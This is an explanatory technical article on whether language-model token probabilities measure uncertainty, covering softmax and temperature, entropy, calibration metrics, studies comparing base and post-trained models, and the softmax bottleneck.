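# Do token probabilities reflect a language model's uncertainty or its architecture?

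## How a language model produces token probabilities, and what uncertainty means

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Many developers interpret the chosen token's probability as the model's confidence in what it wrote. The accuracy of this interpretation is disputed. The probability depends on what the model has learned about the world, but also on how the model converts its internal state into probabilities and on what its training rewarded.

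The dispute matters in practice because software already acts on these numbers. Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025), a guide for developers using Google's Gemini models, shows how to accept a classification automatically when its probability passes a threshold such as 90%, and how to send close calls to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes much the same method for classifying news headlines. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that in a chain of AI agents, confidence can determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Developers who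 set a threshold at 90% therefore have to rely mostly on their own tests.

One of OpenAI's examples suggests why such tests matter. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a short article on Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article had enough information to say which concepts Lovelace built with Charles Babbage. The article only partly covers that question, yet the model assigned a probability of 99.59% to "True". OpenAI comments that this figure measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

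### From context to probability

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, explains the computation step by step. A tokenizer splits the text so far, called the context, into tokens. The network's layers process these tokens and produce a vector of $d$ numbers at the last position, called the hidden state $h$. This vector can carry information from the entire context because attention lets each position draw on earlier ones.

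The output layer then turns the hidden state into scores. It is a matrix with one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, which usually means tens or hundreds of thousands of rows. The score of token $i$, its logit, is the dot product of that row with the hidden state:

$$z_i = w_i^\top h$$

Some models also add a token-specific constant to each score. The rows stay fixed after training, so a token's score changes between contexts only because $h$ changes.

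Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides by the sum so that the values add up to one. Because of that division, each token's probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

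Suppose a toy model has $d = 2$ and a vocabulary of three tokens. For the context "The capital of Australia is", its hidden state is $h = (1, 0.5)$. The rows of its output layer are $(2, 0)$ for "Canberra", $(0.5, 1)$ for "Sydney" and $(-0.5, 1)$ for "Melbourne", so the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the third column below. The last two columns are used in the discussion of temperature that follows.

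| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

Commercial interfaces usually report a token's probability as a logprob, which is the natural logarithm of that probability. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and lower values mean less likely tokens. Dong gives the example of a model labeling the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 97.9%, while "Positive" (−4.8219) and "Negative" (−5.6293) each have a probability below 1%.

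Temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the leading token, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Dividing the scores by the same positive number preserves their order, so "Canberra" stays ahead of "Sydney" and "Sydney" ahead of "Melbourne" at every temperature. But the probability of "Canberra" ranges from 0.51 to 0.87 across the table's three probability columns, even though the hidden state is identical in all of them. Interpreting that probability as a degree of belief therefore requires specifying the temperature.

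### The probability of a whole answer

Most answers take several tokens. The model computes each token's probability given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, and the probability of the whole answer $y$ is the product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens. In practice one adds the logprobs, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and twenty give 0.12, although the model assigned the same probability at every step. A common correction takes the $L$-th root, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that even for multiple-choice questions, the measured confidence depends on decisions such as how to allow for length and which tokens count as the answer.

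A model may also split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", an example from *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026). Neither string's probability then reflects the total probability the model gives to heads. One remedy is to sample many answers, group them by meaning and take the share of answers in the largest group, here called semantic confidence.

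### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

A token probability describes one option. Entropy describes how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.83 nats, and the maximum for three options is 1.10. The example's entropy falls to 0.44 at $T = 0.5$ and rises to 1.02 at $T = 2$.

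Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this pattern holds for any single distribution, so raising the temperature never lowers its entropy. They also show that the rule can fail for whole texts, because decoders apply temperature separately at each token. Their counterexample has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is a 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is nearly a coin flip, while after a 0 it is almost certain. Raising the temperature from $T = 0.1$ to $T = 0.5$ makes the first token less likely to be a 1, so the second token is uncertain less often, and the entropy of the pair falls slightly, from about 1.08 to 1.05 nats. The effect is small and the model is artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters for real language models.

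Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, regardless of the cause. Researchers distinguish two causes, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. Before a coin toss, for example, nobody can do better than even odds on heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. In both cases the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, so researchers have had to devise separate methods to tell the two apart.

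For language models, aleatoric uncertainty also covers questions with several good answers. The distinction matters when a system has to decide what to do next, because looking something up can help with the Swahili word but not with the coin.

It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that some further information could remove than as uncertainty that shrinks with more data, as textbooks often do. More of the same training text may not supply that information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the textbook definition is too loose. Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one can collect. Suppose a hidden fair bit determines the answer in situation B, while all the training data come from situation A, where the answers are coin flips unrelated to the bit. More data from A would not help with a question about B,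 but a single observation from B would resolve it completely.

A model's token probabilities need not reflect either kind of uncertainty. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 to flip a coin and reply only with the result. The model answered "heads" in all ten samples, with a token probability of about 1.0, and adding the word "fair" to the prompt barely changed the probability.

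### Calibration and ranking

To evaluate a confidence score, we need a set of answers, the confidence $c_i$ in each, and a judgement $y_i$ of whether each was right (1) or wrong (0). The score can be good in two ways.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ranking is how well the confidence scores place right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

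The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Within each bin $m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$ out of $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

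The result depends on how one draws the bins. The Brier score avoids bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). A forecaster can bring ECE to zero by reporting the overall average every time, but this does not minimize the Brier score, which depends on ranking as well as calibration.

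AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

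The six invented answers below have two scores each, one well ranked but badly calibrated and the other a constant.

| Answer | Correct? | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| B | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C | no | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| D | yes | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| E | no | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| F | no | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.50 |

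Score 1 averages 96%, but half the answers are wrong, so its calibration error is large. It still ranks the answers almost correctly. Among the nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer scores higher only in the pair of D and C. A rule that automatically accepts every answer scoring above 90% would accept all six, including the three wrong ones. A threshold of 95.5% would accept four, three of them right, but we can find that threshold only by checking which answers are right.

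Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since it ignores whether the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. That seems right for a user who has to take a stated 96% at face value. But a developer with labelled cases can use them to choose a threshold or fit a temperature, and so repair much of the calibration. This doesn't work on Score 2, because it doesn't rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

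Fitting a temperature can, however, change how questions rank by confidence. AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences, and Sarfati and colleagues count temperature among such rescalings. That is correct when each question has two options. With more options, temperature can reorder the questions, even though it never reorders the options within one. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four options. One image has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so the first has the more confident top answer. At a temperature of 0.3, the top answers have probabilities of 0.59 and 0.77, and the second image ranks higher because sharpening also raises the first image's close runner-up.

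### Three views of the number

Researchers interpret token probabilities in three partly compatible ways. The first view is that the probabilities measure what the model knows. Its main source is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which Mattei and Loureiro cite for the finding that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text. The second view is that the output layer distorts the probabilities. This argument goes back to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017). The bottleneck is that a hidden state with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens cannot produce every distribution. Wagner and Abend defend the third view, that token probabilities reflect which text is likely to follow or which response the training favoured, rather than how likely a statement about the world is to be true.

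## The view that token probabilities measure what the model knows

The argument that token probabilities measure what a model knows starts with how base models, which learn only to predict text, are trained. At each step, the model receives a penalty that is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so training that keeps lowering the loss should also push the probabilities toward those frequencies.

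### Why the loss rewards true frequencies

For a single token the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that a certain kind of question has the answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and nothing in the context helps the model to tell the cases apart. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

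The slope of this curve is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = 0.7$. The loss rises on either side, as the second column below shows.

| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss (nats) | Average score at one point per correct sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.70 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper. The last column shows an improper rule, under which the model samples an answer and earns a point if it is right. The model then does best by giving "yes" a probability of 1. Post-training (later training on instructions, human preferences or checkable rewards) often uses objectives closer to this rule, so the argument from the loss applies most directly to base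 models. Later studies of reinforcement learning examine its effect on calibration.

The calculation also assumes that the model is trained on many identical cases. Real contexts rarely repeat, so a model has to generalize from similar ones. The loss pushes the probabilities toward the right frequencies only across groups of contexts that the model can distinguish. How far this carries over to questions about the world has to be tested.

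### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

The simplest test uses questions with one-token answers, such as the letter of an option. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran it on Anthropic's base models, which had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of lettered questions, including logic problems that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of a few solved examples to the prompt.

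The results depended heavily on the question format. The model had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise it could divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples did not fix this. Good calibration on ordinary lettered questions may therefore show only that a model can weigh the listed options against each other, not that it can judge whether any of them is true.

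Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models could judge a proposed answer, by asking them if it was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without solved examples, it mostly gave "true" a probability near 50%, whether or not the answer was right. Solved examples improved its calibration, and showing it several of its own alternative answers helped it judge short answers.

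In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model with an extra output that predicted, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The training labels came from sampling 30 answers to each trivia question. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on grade-school mathematics and 0.61 on completing passages from stories. So before the network writes anything, it carries usable information about what it can answer, but a predictor trained on one kind of question transfers only partly to others.

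OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known pair of calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to each option closely matched how often that option was correct. After post-training, the match was much worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in a model trained on human preferences, but found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three different evaluations. At least in that model, post-training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without destroying the information in them.

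Newer base models still do well on this kind of test. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. The six base models had expected calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10. Their post-trained counterparts, used in the normal chat format, were all more accurate but had calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.42.

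These errors are averaged over all four options, including the ones the model did not choose, which makes them look smaller. If a model gives its top option 97% and each of the others 1%, and is right 80% of the time, its top answer is overconfident by 17 percentage points, but the average error over all four options is 8.5 points. The comparison between base and post-trained models is still fair because the method is the same for both, but a developer who acts only on the top answer should expect a larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

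In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) asked models to sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories by writing out the category's name. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, had an inconsistent effect on calibration on this task and did not always harm it.

The measurement may explain part of the difference from the MMLU results. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the exact text the model generated, which they describe as an approximate proxy for its confidence in a category. Their prompts also contained no solved examples. A base model may keep writing after the category's name, which changes the probability of the text without changing the answer. Still, base models' clear advantage on lettered options may not carry over to short free-text answers, even when the prompt lists every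 category.

### From tokens to meanings

Most answers are longer than a single letter, and the cross-entropy loss has no term for their meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, gives the most developed argument that calibration should still extend to meanings.

They start with a function $B$ that groups answers. It takes a question $x$ and a complete answer $z$ and returns a class, so that "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all fall into one class. The model's probability for a class $k$ is the total probability of the strings in it:

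$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Semantic confidence, written $c$ below, is the probability of the largest class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions where $c$ is 70%, the largest class has the correct meaning 70% of the time.

Suppose a model falls short of this, and its leading meaning is right only 60% of the time when $c$ is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a simple edit would then lower its loss. Whenever $c$ is 70%, multiply the probability of every string in the leading class by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3, which brings the leading class down to 60%. In the 60% of cases where the leading meaning is right, the loss rises by $\ln(7/6) = 0.154$. In the other 40% it falls by $\ln(4/3) = 0.288$. The average change is

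$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023 \text{ nats}$$

The wording of the correct answer doesn't matter here, because the probability of every string in a class changes by the same factor. A loss computed on tokens can therefore correct a model's confidence in meanings.

The general version allows any edit that depends on $c$. It multiplies the strings of the leading class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Let $a$ be 1 if the leading meaning is correct and 0 if it is not. As one begins to apply the edit with strength $\varepsilon$, the average loss changes at the rate

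$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - a)\big]$$

If no such edit can lower the loss, this rate must be zero for every choice of $\tau$. The average of $a$ must then equal $c$ at every level of confidence, which is the definition of calibration. The converse also holds. The loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, so if the rate is zero, the edit cannot lower the loss at any strength. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no such edit can lower its loss. This equivalence holds for any way of grouping answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version for models that satisfy these conditions only approximately.

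The next claim, that training removes these improvements, rests on the assumption that a base model has no remaining improvement it could easily have learned. This is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one, but nobody has proved it for language models. Correcting small errors also reduces the loss very little. At 70% confidence, correcting a 10-point gap reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question, while correcting a 2-point gap reduces it by only about 0.001. On this account, base models should be roughly calibrated, with small errors left over.

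It remains to say when an edit is easy to learn. A language model cannot adjust the probability of a whole answer directly. It has to make the adjustment one token at a time:

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\Big[1 + \big(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\big)\, g(z_{\le i})\Big]$$

Here $g(z_{\le i})$ is the probability that an answer beginning with these tokens will end up with the leading meaning. For example, a model might start its answer about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's" 40% and "Sydney" 20%, and "It's" might lead to Canberra three times out of four. Its semantic confidence in Canberra is 70%. To reduce this to 60%, it has to lower "Canberra" to 34% and "It's" to 39%, and raise "Sydney" to 27%. It can do so only if, before writing the first word, it has an estimate of its overall confidence and of where "It's" is likely to lead.

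This gives the theory its main prediction. A base model should be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It need not know which answer is correct. The support for each part of the argument differs:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no edit based on its confidence lowers the loss | Proved |
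| Training on text leaves no easily learned improvement | Assumed, with a related theorem as partial support |
| A model that can estimate where its answer is heading needs only a small additional circuit to make the edit | Proved, but it concerns what a network can represent, not what training will find |
| Base models are calibrated when they can predict their own answers from the question | Conjecture, supported by experiments |

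### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). In each prompt they gave five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where string matching was not enough. They ran more than 650 evaluations.

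| Model and answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | Yes | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base, full sentence | Yes | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, short answer | No | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, full sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

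On the competition problems, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, between 0.017 and 0.031 when they answered directly and between 0.20 and 0.23 with chain of thought. The errors of the post-trained versions ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, depending on the answer style. To have an error of 0.95, a model must be almost completely confident in answers that are almost always wrong. That error may reflect how these models react to a request for a bare answer as much as what they know about mathematics.

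A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B tests the role of the loss more directly. The first was the base model, and the second was trained further on example conversations, still with cross-entropy loss. The third also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones and does not use a proper loss. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. In the conference version of the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues write more broadly that instruction tuning breaks calibration, but this comparison suggests that the training objective matters more than the instructions.

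Chain-of-thought reasoning makes the answers more accurate but can leave the model underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of a base model's 50 answers was almost always right, but it often led by a modest margin. If 30 of the 50 answers are right and the rest differ from one another, the semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is right nearly every time. According to the theory, this happens because the model cannot predict its final answer to a multi-step problem before working through the steps, so it lacks the information it would need to adjust its confidence from the first token.

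To test this explanation, they trained small add-on modules to produce the model's usual distribution of final answers directly from the question. They used grade-school problems and tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with all three answer styles. Where the module could match the distribution closely, the model's calibration error was low. The 15 results fit the theory, but most of the poor matches were the chain-of-thought cases, which differ from the others in many ways. The smallest model answering in full sentences is more informative, because it did not reason step by step, yet its module also matched poorly and its calibration was poor.

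Semantic calibration in base models did not improve with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. However, Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Small models may have done worse there because they can't use the letters correctly, though neither experiment tested this.

The findings support the view as it applies to semantic confidence, which took 50 samples per question to estimate. The probability of a single string matches semantic confidence only when each answer can be written in just one way, as with lettered options. So a base model's distribution over answers carries calibrated information, but a developer who logs the token probabilities of one response may not see it.

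### Token probability against stated confidence

The theory doesn't guarantee calibration for post-trained models, which are the ones most people use. Their token probabilities may still rank right answers above wrong ones. Bentegeac and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*), using 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They tested nine models, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Each model chose an answer letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

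The stated confidence was of little use. Typical values ran from 90 to 100 depending on the model, and they were high for right and wrong answers alike. Token probability ranked the answers better in every model:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Accuracy above the best token-probability threshold | Accuracy below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
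| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The ranking tended to be better in more accurate models. It was close to chance when small models answered questions from mainland China's exam, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smaller Llama. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on too little Chinese text. If so, a model's probabilities are less informative in areas that its training data covers poorly, where users most need a warning.

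The token probabilities were overconfident too. GPT-4o's calibration error was under 10 percentage points, but the smaller models were less well calibrated. The Brier score for token probability ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for the smaller Gemma 2 model. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers rounded to 100%, so a rule that accepted every answer above 90% would have let through many errors that a stricter rule would have caught. Similar probabilities can also correspond to very different accuracy in different models. In an earlier study of the same exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

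The nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and every question had a single correct letter. The study is good evidence that a token probability can contain information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. It doesn't show that the same holds for a paragraph of medical advice.

### Calibration holds on average

Even the strongest version of this view is a claim about sets of questions. A calibrated confidence of 70% does not show which answers are wrong, and the figure may not hold for a particular kind of question. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 50 answers about geography, of which 45 are right, and to 50 answers about medicine, of which 25 are right. It is perfectly calibrated over the 100 answers, but only half of its answers about medicine are right.

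Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should have corrected this if the model can easily recognize which topic a question belongs to, because lowering its confidence on medicine and raising it on geography would reduce the loss. They say this is why one base model can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. But training can correct only differences that the model can detect. The model will give similar confidence to two questions that look equally familiar to it, even if it has learned a correct fact about one and a false one about the other.

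The loss also treats whatever text followed as the right answer. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model predicts the text well by giving the misconception a high probability. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that set, but they showed the model lettered options that included the correct answer. The third view covers a further objection, that a model's answers don't report how likely events are.

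## The view that the output layer distorts token probabilities

The argument from the training loss holds only if a model can output the true frequencies once it has learned them. The output layer may prevent this. It computes tens of thousands of probabilities from the $d$ numbers in the hidden state, using the same weights in every context. Even without rounding errors, it cannot produce some distributions. A network could therefore hold the right information in its earlier layers and still output the wrong probabilities. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck and derived it from the rank of a matrix.

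### Why the rank is limited

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Let $S$ be the $N \times d$ matrix whose rows are the model's hidden states in $N$ contexts, and let $W$ be the $V \times d$ weight matrix of the output layer, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The product $SW^\top$ contains every token's logit in every context. Each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of $W$, so its rank is at most $d$.

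To turn logits into logprobs, the softmax subtracts one number from every logit in a context, namely the logarithm of that context's denominator. If the vector $c$ holds these numbers, then

$$\log P = SW^\top - c\,\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The subtracted matrix repeats a single number across each row, so its rank is 1, and it can raise the total by at most one:

$$\text{rank}(\log P) \le d + 1$$

Let $A$ be the matrix of true log probabilities, assuming that every token has nonzero probability in every context. If the rank of $A$ is greater than $d+1$, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. A deeper network before the output layer would not help, because the proof already allows any hidden state in each context.

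The limit is visible in real models. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, collected the logprobs of GPT-2 XL, which has a hidden state of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. As they added more contexts, the rank of the resulting matrix stopped growing at about 1,600. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) cites attacks that exploit this pattern through commercial interfaces to extract information about models whose weights are secret.

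Whether the limit matters depends on the rank of $A$, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high, mainly because small changes of context shift the probabilities in many different ways. "Korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics, but not in a textbook on American history. If $A$ had a rank of a few hundred, weighted sums of a few hundred basic patterns would have to cover all such shifts, and the researchers knew of no such patterns in linguistics. The hypothesis remains open. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) found that a low-rank approximation could fit about 84,000 distributions counted from training text much better than trained models did.

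### Three tokens and one dimension

The smallest example has three tokens and a hidden state with a single number $h$. Let the rows of the output layer be 1, 0 and −1, so that the logits are $(h, 0, -h)$. The probabilities are $e^h$, 1 and $e^{-h}$, each divided by the same sum. Whatever the value of $h$,

$$p_1\,p_3 = p_2^2$$

Suppose the true probabilities in some context are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The left side is then 0.2025 and the right side is 0.01, so no value of $h$ gives this distribution. The average loss is

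$$L(h) = -0.45\,h + 0.45\,h + \ln(e^h + 1 + e^{-h}) = \ln(e^h + 1 + e^{-h})$$

which is lowest at $h = 0$. The best the model can do is to give each token one third. Its entropy is 1.10 nats, while the true distribution has 0.95. The extra 0.15 nats come entirely from the output layer. An earlier layer could have computed all three true probabilities correctly and the result would be the same.

A different set of rows would fit this context perfectly. But the model has to use the same rows everywhere, and other contexts may need the ones it has. With these rows, three different truths lead to the following best fits:

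| True probabilities | Best fit | True entropy | Entropy of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The top two rows have the same output, although the true probabilities are split almost evenly between two tokens in one row and make one token nearly certain in the other. Someone who reads the output as confidence cannot distinguish the two cases.

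The best fit has the higher entropy in all three cases, and this is no accident. Finlayson and colleagues show that when the hidden state minimizes the loss for a context, the output $\hat p$ and the truth $p^*$ satisfy

$$W^\top \hat p = W^\top p^*$$

In the example, this means that $p_1 - p_3$ must be right, while nothing else need be. Writing $Z$ for the softmax denominator, we can use the condition to rewrite the loss:

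$$-\sum_i p_i^* \ln \hat p_i = \ln Z - h^\top W^\top p^* = \ln Z - h^\top W^\top \hat p = -\sum_i \hat p_i \ln \hat p_i$$

The last expression is the entropy of the output. The loss can't be lower than the entropy of the true distribution, so neither can the output's entropy. The equality also holds on average over many contexts whenever no change of temperature would reduce the loss. The bottleneck by itself therefore makes a well-fitted model look less certain than it should. It doesn't explain the overconfidence of post-trained models, because their training no longer minimizes this loss.

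Entropy and the top token's probability can rise together, though, as in the last row of the table, where the top token's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.616. A developer would then overestimate the model's confidence from the top token's probability and underestimate it from the entropy.

Yang and colleagues proposed to avoid the limit with a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several distributions from different vectors and averages the probabilities. Two softmaxes are enough for the first row of the table. The output is about (0.889, 0.100, 0.011) with $h = 2.18$ and the reverse with $h = -2.18$, so the average is (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). Averaging the two values of $h$ before the softmax would give $h = 0$ and the uniform distribution again. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the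 exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss fell by about 0.05 nats per token.

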